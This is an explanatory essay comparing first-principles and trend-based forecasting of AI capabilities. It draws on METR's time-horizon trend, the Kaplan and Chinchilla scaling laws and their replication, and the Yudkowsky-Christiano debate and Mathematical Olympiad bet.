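# Theory versus trend in AI forecasting: scaling arguments, first-principles predictions and their track records

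## Two ways to predict what AI systems will be able to do

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating which tasks AI systems will be able to perform, and when. Governments, companies and researchers use these estimates to plan regulation, investment and safety work. Most forecasters use one of two methods, which *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) compares. A first-principles prediction comes from a model of how something works, based for instance on the mathematics of learning, the amount of text in existence, or the number of operations a brain performs. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, usually over time, without modelling what drives it. The two methods sometimes give opposite answers.

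### A proof and a chart

Two papers from 2025 used different methods, one theoretical and one based on trends, to assess what AI agents can do. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision and run on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argued from the theory of computation that LLM agents cannot perform or check tasks beyond a certain complexity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) plotted the length of the software tasks that agents complete against the release dates of the underlying models. The steeper of its two trend lines reached month-long tasks in 2027.

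The proof compares the number of operations an LLM performs with the number a task requires. An LLM reads text as tokens, each a word or part of one ("walk" and "ed" in "walked"). To process a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, it performs roughly N² · d arithmetic operations. Sikka and Sikka counted 109,243,372,873 operations in a small Llama model for any prompt of 17 tokens, whether it was about renewable energy or a quadratic equation. They then applied the time-hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), which shows that some problems can be solved in a given number of steps but not in a much smaller number. A task that needs on the order of n³ steps, where n is the size of the problem stated in the prompt, will require more than N² · d operations if n is large enough. The model's answer will then be wrong, or right by accident. Checking an answer can take just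 as much computation. Confirming by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest takes about 10¹⁷ comparisons.

Landymore, in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, reported the result as a claimed hard limit on agents and noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed. The theorem supports a much weaker claim than that headline, because its limit of N² · d operations applies to producing one token. A model that writes ten thousand tokens of working before it answers performs ten thousand such computations, and a model that writes and runs a program passes the work to an ordinary computer. Sikka and Sikka considered "reasoning" models, which write out long working, but doubted that the extra tokens help, because each step has the same computational limit and the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. They presented this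 as intuition and left the rigorous analysis for later work. The practical conclusion therefore rests on a remark about token budgets, which developers can raise. A person cannot compare 10¹⁷ routes by hand either, so the theorem does not distinguish human work from the work of agents.

Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assembled 170 software and research tasks that take a skilled person between a second and 30 hours. They ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

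A month of work, or 167 hours, is about six and a half doublings beyond o3. Getting there would take 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling, or a little over two and a half years at 143 days, the pace Kwa and colleagues found among models from 2024 alone. They had low confidence in the faster pace, which was based on seven models. Their central estimate for month-long tasks was mid-2029. They also said that most of their uncertainty came from outside the calculation, because the trend might change and results on automatically scored tasks might not carry over to ordinary work.

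### Tokens, loss and power laws

Many of the arguments over AI forecasting concern compute, a more basic quantity than task length. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. Language models begin with pre-training, usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict each next token in a large body of text by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Pre-training compute is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so doubling both quadruples the compute.

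The measure of success is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better.

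That number cannot reach zero. Almost every writer continues "the capital of France is" the same way, but "she opened the door and saw" has hundreds of reasonable continuations, and a model cannot learn from any amount of training which one a given author chose. The loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data is called the irreducible loss. The rest is the reducible loss, the only part that further training can remove.

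Experimenters have found that the reducible loss falls roughly as a power law. In the general form,

loss = irreducible loss + constant / resource^exponent

where the resource may be compute, parameters or training tokens. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give this form for parameters and for data, and attach a condition: it holds for one resource when the others are not the bottleneck. Under a power law, each multiplication of the resource by a given factor removes the same fraction of the reducible loss. The exponent sets how large that fraction is.

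If the exponent is 0.05 and there is no irreducible loss, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, reducing it by about 11%. A hundred times the compute reduces it by 21%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times the compute. With an exponent of 0.5, it would take only four times the compute.

Irreducible loss matters for long extrapolations. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a pure power law is a straight line, but adding an irreducible loss makes it bend. The bend is hard to see over a short range. The table compares two invented curves that start from the same loss at the same slope. One has an exponent of 0.05 and no irreducible loss, and the other has an exponent of 0.1 and an irreducible loss of 1.5.

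| Compute, relative to the start | Loss: exponent 0.05, no floor | Loss: exponent 0.1, floor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.69 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.06 | 1.69 |

A team whose experiments covered a tenfold range of compute would struggle to tell these curves apart, since they differ by less than 1% over that range. At a million times the compute they differ by a quarter, and in the last row the first curve is well below the second curve's lower limit. A close fit to the available data therefore does not guarantee a good forecast far beyond it. The formula also does not show how much a given fall in loss improves a model's performance on tasks that people care about.

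### Derived laws, fitted laws and time trends

People in AI forecasting use "law" for quite different things, which often confuses arguments about whether to trust "the scaling laws".

Aerodynamics has laws derived from theory. The equations of fluid motion follow from Newton's mechanics, and they imply that, well below the speed of sound, air flows in the same pattern around two bodies of the same shape if they have the same Reynolds number, which combines size, speed, density and viscosity. An engineer can therefore learn about a large wing by testing a small one in a wind tunnel. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the same number indicates whether flow through a pipe will be smooth or turbulent, even though the turbulent motion itself is extremely hard to calculate. The derivation also shows where the rule stops applying.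 Near the speed of sound, the air compresses appreciably, so one of the premises fails and the engineer needs a second number.

Most AI scaling laws have no such derivation. Researchers train a series of models, measure the loss of each, choose the constants that fit best, and extend the curve to more compute than anyone has yet used. The Chinchilla formula, which covers both model size and data, was fitted this way. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), which offers its own derivation, says researchers often treat scaling laws as "observational constants rather than derived mathematical necessities". Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. They judge that no existing framework robustly predicts the exponents in advance from the data and the model's design across realistic settings. There is at least one claimed exception.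 For the case where data is the limiting resource, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) computes the exponent from measured properties of text.

A fitted law is worth keeping even if no one has derived it. Simon and colleagues note that Kepler's and Boyle's laws also began as regularities in data and were explained later. Boyle's law was useful long before anyone had a working theory of gases, but it fails at high pressure, which can't be predicted from the formula alone. Fitted scaling laws have the same weakness. Lavie and colleagues caution that the exponents need not be universal, since they can change with how a team prepares its data, and that even the power-law form may be an artefact of considering too few alternatives when fitting.

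Kwa and colleagues' chart belongs to another category because its horizontal axis is calendar time. Models have improved over the years because developers have bought more compute, found better algorithms and trained models more directly for work as agents, and a trend over time combines all these effects. A fitted law in compute contains no dates, so a forecaster who wants a date must also predict how much compute developers will buy. If spending stalled, the time trend could break while the fitted law stayed accurate. Kwa and colleagues expected that limits on compute could slow their trend, and that training for agency or the automation of AI research was more likely to speed it up.

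Time trends also depend on the tasks used to measure them. When METR (2026) replaced its suite of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The individual horizons look less reliable than the doubling time, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

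A trend can be steady on benchmarks and still be a poor guide to real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply, with the gap widening through 2026. METR's newer results partly support this concern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's evaluations of abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Forecasters who extend the trend therefore need to specify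 which kind of work they are predicting.

### How to judge a prediction

Four questions help in judging a prediction by either method, and the two papers from 2025 show what each can uncover.

Kwa and colleagues made a dated, specific prediction. They named a task length, a success rate, a kind of work and a range of years, so anyone can check it. Sikka and Sikka gave no date. They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without properly carrying out the computation. An agent that returns the right answer therefore does not refute their claim, which makes the claim very hard to test from the outside.

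A forecast should also be tested out-of-sample, on data that played no part in making it, because a flexible enough curve can fit any past data. Kwa and colleagues checked that the data from 2023 to 2025, excluding the shortest tasks, reproduce the trend since 2019. That is encouraging, but the team already had the earlier results, and only models released afterwards could provide a real test. Researchers can test a scaling law out-of-sample by fitting the curve on small models, recording a prediction of a large model's loss, and only then training the large model.

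If a derivation and a trend line pointed to the same outcome, that outcome does little to show which method is better. The comparison also has to use forecasts made at the same time, because a chart from late 2026 includes an extra year of evidence that a derivation from 2025 lacked.

The final question is which assumption the result depended on most. A long argument often depends mainly on one premise, which may not be the one that gets the most space. The proof depended on the size of the token budget, which it covers in part of a paragraph near the end. The chart depended on a constant rate of growth, and shortening the doubling time from 207 days to 143 makes the predicted date for month-long tasks more than a year earlier. A forecast that comes true after its main assumption has failed was probably lucky. If a forecast fails because one input changed, such as the amount that developers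 spend, the rest of the reasoning may still be usable with that input corrected.

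## The dispute over method and the bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano began a long written debate about how AI will develop, and much of it concerned what counts as a good prediction. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very capable AI. Christiano had worked on safety at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Both thought AI could end in catastrophe, but they disagreed about whether people could see it coming from ordinary trends.

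Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Yudkowsky had already had a version of this argument with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, in a debate followed by thousands of blog readers. Hanson expected a gradual revolution over decades or centuries, in which each invention makes the next one possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

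### Smooth trends and sudden thresholds

Christiano argued that if an AI system could earn a fortune, a slightly worse one could earn slightly less, so somebody would have had good reason to build the worse one first. In his view, when many well-funded teams work on the same technology, they make the easy improvements as soon as these become possible, so performance rises in small steps. Big jumps happen mostly in neglected areas, where the first serious team can make years of easy improvements at once. Christiano expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars, so he expected AI to develop much as semiconductors or aircraft had. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

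He reasoned the same way about AI that improves AI. Suppose human researchers need about a year to make their systems twice as good. As AI takes over more of the work, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. AI overtakes the human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so progress at that point should be about as fast as it was just before, and observers would see the acceleration building.

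Yudkowsky argued that small changes in design can produce large changes in effect. One of his examples was the nuclear reactor, in which each fission releases neutrons that cause further fissions. The multiplication factor is the size of each generation of neutrons relative to the last. At 0.999, the reaction dies away, and after 10,000 generations only about one part in 22,000 remains. At 1.001, the reaction grows 22,000-fold over the same number of generations. A chart of the multiplication factor would show nothing remarkable between those two values. He made a similar point about evolution, noting that chimpanzees have nearly all the biological machinery of a human brain but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

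Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, but developers try to make each AI system useful, so they should find the moderately capable designs that evolution passed over. Yudkowsky answered that this shows only that AI might differ from evolution, and gives no reason to expect the particular smooth curve Christiano had in mind. He had a point, since a forecaster who knows that a comparison is imperfect still doesn't know which curve to draw instead. But the reactor is also only a comparison, and it isn't based on any measurement of AI.

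The two had more trouble finding something to test. Yudkowsky said that his confident claims were about a late stage, when AI systems were well beyond human ability. He expected the path to that stage to be turbulent and said he could predict little about it. For the next few years, he extrapolated trends much as Christiano did. A theory like this can still be sound, just as someone can predict that an ice cube in a warm room will become a puddle without predicting the shapes it takes as it melts. But years of observation may provide no evidence for or against the theory.

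Christiano complained that Yudkowsky counted such observations anyway. Yudkowsky held that several systems had surprised people who expected gradual progress: AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016; GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020; and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Christiano said that they had not surprised him much and offered to bet on any question in AI, science or technology. He argued that a theorist who could not say beforehand what to expect could not claim afterwards that events had confirmed the theory. Yudkowsky replied that being unsurprised by GPT-3 in retrospect earned no credit either, and both criticisms seem right. He added that if Christiano thought the future was orderly, he could publish forecasts without waiting for an opponent.

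Go was the only case they examined with numbers. From 1980 to 2015 Go programs improved by about one stone a year, a stone being the usual unit of handicap. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had extended a similar rate and suggested that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo did it in two years. Christiano first put DeepMind's later Go programs about five years ahead of the trend. After redoing the comparison with Elo ratings, which measure strength from game results, he raised this to probably ten years, which he conceded was a lot more than five. He still considered Go a poor guide to AI in general because so few people had worked on it. Yudkowsky recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, but readers found that two forecasting sites had put it at about 65% shortly before the match. By then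 forecasters knew that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, which was better evidence than the 35-year trend.

### Confidence before the test

Yudkowsky had defended early confidence in a theory long before this debate, in his 2007 essay *Einstein's Arrogance*. In 1919 Arthur Eddington led an expedition to test general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by observing a solar eclipse. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations contradicted his theory, he replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argued that this reply was less arrogant than it sounds.

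He measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds on a hypothesis. If one of 100 million equally likely hypotheses is true, raising it to even odds takes about 27 bits, because 2²⁷ is roughly 134 million. Another ten bits raise the odds to about a thousand to one. Nearly three quarters of the evidence is therefore needed just to single out the hypothesis, before it becomes more likely than not.

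Einstein chose his equations from a far larger set of possibilities, so he must already have had a great deal of evidence to find the right ones. It would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough to make the equations worth considering but too little to make them likely. People also use evidence inefficiently, so anyone who finds the right equations probably has more evidence than an ideal reasoner would need. On this view, the eclipse could add only a little to the evidence Einstein already had.

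The argument's weak point is its assumption that evidence led the theorist to the hypothesis. A theorist can also arrive at one through analogy, taste or a mistake, and may feel just as sure of it. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier deduced the existence of an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune within a degree of the position he gave. In 1859 he reasoned the same way from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit and proposed a planet close to the Sun. Nobody ever confirmed one, and general relativity later explained the anomaly.

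Einstein's position in 1919 was unusually strong. His equations had to agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak and with special relativity where gravity is negligible. They also had to explain why all bodies fall at the same rate, which experimenters had confirmed with great precision. Few simple equations meet all these conditions. In 1915 he had used them to calculate the unexplained part of Mercury's motion, 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), without adjusting any constant. They also implied that starlight would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds at the edge of the Sun, which astronomers could measure during the eclipse. Even so, the timing of his confidence mattered, because in 1911, with the theory incomplete, he had predicted only half as much bending. The outbreak of war in 1914 stopped an expedition from testing that wrong figure.

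*Einstein's Arrogance* makes a reasonable case for trusting a tightly constrained quantitative theory before its decisive test, but it lends much less support to a verbal theory of AI progress. The claim that capability will jump once a system becomes general enough leaves open where the threshold lies, how large the jump will be and when it will come. Because the claim covers so many possible futures, it takes few bits of evidence to single out, and the fact that somebody has thought of it is weak evidence that it is true. The supporting cases, such as human evolution and the atomic bomb, are few, and Yudkowsky knew them when he formed the theory. Unlike gravity, AI progress also depends on budgets and on what developers choose to train.

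### The terms of the bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find an event they disagreed about that would happen soon enough to be useful. Rapid economic growth was one candidate. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the post that set out their eventual wager, Christiano gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky expected AI to end the world before it transformed the economy, so he could hardly win such a bet until the world was about to end.

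In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano found that they disagreed about AI's prospects at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems, each worth seven points. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if AI won a gold medal in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1%, and soon afterwards put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 at less than 4%.

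Christiano then went through some past papers. In some years a contestant could win gold by solving only four problems, and some kinds of problem, including much of the geometry, can be tackled by mechanical methods that would take a student far too long. An AI would also have four contests in which to get a favorable set of problems. He doubled his estimate for gold to 8%, but kept 4% for solving the hardest problem in any of those years. He also set a rule for identifying that problem. It would normally be problem 6, but would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Yudkowsky had given at least 16% for gold, without a comparable study of the papers.

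Christiano published the terms in early 2022. They required an AI built before the contest to be capable of winning gold under contest conditions, including the time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. He treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. Silver and bronze would not count, because he thought they were much more likely.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, whose solutions the contest's own graders had marked. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the time limits.

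One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought that OpenAI's announcement did not yet meet the bet's standard but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Christiano noted on the page for a market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes given the deadline as "end of 2025" and sometimes meant before the 2025 contest. According to another commenter, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

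His other forecast held up. Neither company's system solved problem 6 in 2025. The forecast had come closer to failing in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But under Christiano's rule problem 3 counted instead, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and the systems failed to solve problem 3. They also took up to three days on some problems, far beyond the time limit.

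### What one win is worth

To work out how far the result should shift opinion, divide the probability that one forecaster gave to it by the probability that the other gave. This is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies whatever odds an observer held beforehand:

new odds = old odds × (0.16 / 0.08) = old odds × 2

An observer who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67% to 33%. An observer who began at four to one for Christiano should still favour him by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Measured in bits, as in *Einstein's Arrogance*, the gold was one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, while no gold would have been about an eighth of a bit for Christiano.

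The bet was unlikely to provide much evidence. If 16% was the right figure, Yudkowsky's average gain would have been about 0.05 bits, since he would lose a little most of the time. If 8% was right, Christiano's average gain would have been about 0.04 bits. At these rates, an expected gain of one bit would take at least twenty such questions, which is why Christiano wanted a larger set of bets.

Even a factor of two may be too generous. One commenter thought 1.05 more sensible because neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved his original statement about weights to a footnote. Readers wanted to know whose picture of AI was better, but the wager compared guesses made after a few hours of thought at most. Both men had also thought the outcome unlikely. Someone who had said 50% would have beaten Yudkowsky by a factor of three, and one commenter had already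 posted 30%. Forecasters in scored tournaments were mostly too low as well.

Christiano had listed in advance how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%. His probability of a sudden takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities very quickly, would rise from 30% to about 50%. In odds, these are also factors of about two, so he planned to change his views on AI about as much as his view of Yudkowsky.

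A lesson about method is harder to find. Christiano warned that the bet tested a particular intuition and had little bearing on trend extrapolation, "since we have ~no trend to extrapolate". He was working from the early results of an OpenAI theorem prover, a guess that more effort would bring some quick gains, and another guess about how much harder Olympiad problems were. Yudkowsky suspected that the field lacked an idea comparable to the combination of neural networks and search that had worked for Go. The winning systems were language models trained to reason at length. That training might count as the missing idea, but Yudkowsky had not named it or derived his 16% from a theory.

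### Tasks that AI can and cannot yet do

Erdil thinks that once AI systems can do a task at some minimal level, past results are often the more reliable guide to how fast they will improve. For tasks they cannot do, or do very badly, he prefers to reason from first principles by considering how much data exists, what resources it takes to tell the system whether it succeeded, and what the human brain needs to do the same thing. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it cannot yet do, so forecasters who look only at current abilities will tend to predict too little.

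The Olympiad bet fits the first half of this rule. In 2021 machines could solve very few Olympiad problems, Christiano found no usable trend, and his estimate was too low. The bet does not test the second half because nobody in it had made a first-principles prediction.

Erdil supports his thesis with forecasts that have failed or that he expects to fail. In 2012 Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, and extrapolated that reaching it would take a century or longer. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that a computer can do only what a programmer can write down as rules. Deep learning made that assumption false, because networks learn procedures that no programmer understands. Later in the decade economists described AI as "prediction machines", since the most successful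 systems of the time classified images or forecast outcomes, but the systems that came next could write and draw.

These examples show different mistakes. Hanson did extrapolate. Frey and Osborne had a model of how computers work, so theirs was a first-principles prediction with a false premise. The economists' account of prediction machines was right about the mechanism, since a language model learns by predicting tokens, but they failed to foresee what good enough prediction would make possible. Erdil's cases are strong evidence against assuming that future AI will do today's tasks a little better and more cheaply, but weaker evidence against extending a measured series, especially one like METR's time horizon, where the tasks become longer as the models improve.

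Erdil's most detailed criticism is of a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which estimates that AI will raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction of the calculation, language models could affect about 20% of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages, and automation would pay for itself in about 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Labour costs on these tasks would fall by 30%. Labour is about half of their total cost, so the total would fall by 15% and productivity would rise by 17.6% (1/0.85 = 1.176). Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

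Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for slightly better language models, but he objects to the 20% because it fixes in advance which tasks AI can affect. If that share rose to 60% and nothing else changed, the same calculation would give 2.4%. He points to a 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng, which did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. A forecaster who held that list fixed would have missed most of what made AI valuable nine years later.

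Erdil also predicted from first principles that AI would catch up with people sooner in scientific reasoning than in sight and movement. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement but very little time to refine scientific reasoning, so people should have only a small advantage in reasoning. An influential 2023 study of jobs had instead treated scientific skill as protection against automation. The Olympiad results came four months after he wrote and fit his prediction, but they are only modest support because his essay already included a chart of language models improving sharply at mathematics. His estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2030, which starts from the brain's computing power, rests on much less certain quantities.

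Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, made a similar distinction in his essay series *More Is Different for AI* (2022). Researchers who take what he calls the engineering approach study present systems and expect future problems to resemble those they already see. Those who take the philosophy approach reason about very advanced systems, often through thought experiments, and pay less attention to current details. Steinhardt came from the engineering side, but he defended the philosophy approach with the kind of evidence engineers accept. He pointed out that scaling up AI had repeatedly produced qualitative changes. GPT-3, for example, could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. He argued that engineers should therefore expect more such surprises, and that data from current systems will not reveal what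 they are.

Steinhardt also thought that the philosophers undervalued experiments, because findings about one generation of systems often hold for later ones. He therefore offers a less definite rule than Erdil. Thought experiments can suggest which new behaviours to look for, but they rarely provide a probability or a date.

### Claims about what AI will never do

People can also argue from first principles that AI will hit a ceiling. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, explains why such arguments are hard to defend. The laws of physics rule out reaching the Moon with taller towers or better hot-air balloons. Critics often say that language models have a similar limit, but they rely on plausible assumptions about what the models cannot do rather than on a comparable physical law.

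Carlini, a computer scientist known for his work on the security of machine learning, had made such assumptions himself. Until about 2021 he considered language models entertaining toys, and thought that training on next-token prediction could not produce coherent text beyond a few paragraphs. He now finds the models very useful in his work. Researchers have also overcome other proposed limits, at least in part. Some critics held that a model can never do better than its training data, but models trained on weaker players' chess games played better than anyone had in those games. The limit on computation per token in Sikka and Sikka's proof is another that has been at least partly overcome.

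Even a sound physical limit may apply more narrowly than it seems to. Engineers could correctly show that nobody would ever fit a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but the transistor made that limit irrelevant to computing.

None of this shows that progress will continue, and Carlini does not claim that it does. He suspects that something will eventually stop exponential improvement, though he writes, "I have no earthly idea what that limitation will be". The limit may well be money. NASA's share of the United States federal budget rose tenfold in the three years from 1958 and fourfold in the next four. Someone extending the trend in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a base on the Moon. But the share halved within five years of its peak, though no new physical obstacle had appeared.

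Carlini concludes that forecasters should keep very wide margins of error. He would not be surprised if language models outperformed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if after five years they had only become cheaper and somewhat better. This range is honest about his uncertainty, but it excludes almost nothing, which is the fault that Christiano found in Yudkowsky's theory. But Carlini asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to write down now the specific thing that a language model will never do, and to admit that they were wrong if one does it.

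## Predicting the loss of a large model from small ones

Christiano had almost no trend to extend when he bet on the Olympiad. Developers planning a large pre-training run are better placed, because they can forecast its loss from smaller versions of the model. Some of these forecasts have been very accurate, but the same method encouraged several laboratories to build models that were far too large for their training data.

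### How researchers make a scaling law

A team first fixes the network design, the source of the text and the training settings. It then trains dozens or hundreds of small models with different numbers of parameters and training tokens, and fits the constants of a chosen formula to their measured losses. To forecast the loss of a large model, the team puts that model's parameter and token counts into the fitted formula.

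In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI fitted power laws to the loss of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The exponents were about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for training tokens and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, provided that nothing else limited the model. Doubling the tokens cut it by about 6%, and doubling the compute by about 3%.

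The figure for compute assumes that developers divide it well between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows as compute^0.73 and the best number of tokens as compute^0.27. This implies that a developer with a thousand times more compute should make the model about 150 times larger but use only six or seven times more text. They also advised stopping training well before the loss levelled off.

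"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that its trends would have to flatten eventually, since its formulas had no term for irreducible loss. Two of its laws also contradicted each other if extended far enough. If the data grew as slowly as the paper recommended, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much data. The paper estimated that this would happen at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, but said the figure could be ten times too high or too low. It also said that without a theory, it was difficult to know when to trust the laws.

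### How Chinchilla reversed the advice

Over the next two years, developers mostly made their models larger while keeping the amount of training text about the same. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and the Megatron-Turing model had 530 billion, but each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested this choice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters.

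"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between parameters and training tokens. The first tracked models of different sizes through training and noted which had the lowest loss after each amount of compute. The second trained models of many sizes on each of nine fixed compute budgets. Within a budget, a very small model has too few parameters and a very large one sees too little text, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. The third fitted a single formula to all the final losses. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.73. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate.

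These results suggested a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. The team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and had a lower loss on every part of a large collection of test texts. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's training data, which was four times as large as Gopher's, was more likely to include some of those texts. The comparison was still an out-of-sample test, because Chinchilla used nearly 200 times as much compute as the largest of the nine budgets. The test's main weakness is that it compared only two large models.

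Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier mistake partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it during a run, and a model reaches its best loss only if the rate has come down by the time training stops. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and treated the loss partway through a long run as the result of a short one. The learning rate was still high at that point, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their length. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the schedule made little difference to models trained until their loss levelled off, but they advised developers to stop long before that.

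Another explanation is how they counted parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, because the curves were cleaner without them. These are a small share of the total in a large model, but one of their smallest networks had about 390,000 parameters by their count and another 6.4 million in its embeddings. Later research traced much of the disagreement to this choice, which would mean that it made their advice worse even though it improved the fit.

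### The formula and its correction

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their final losses is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss. The next term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

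Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP). For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. For Chinchilla this gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, which means it gives the correct next token a probability of about one in seven, on a geometric average. For Gopher the formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99. Gopher's extra parameters lower its predicted loss by 0.03 relative to Chinchilla's, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.09.

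These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research group Epoch AI, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

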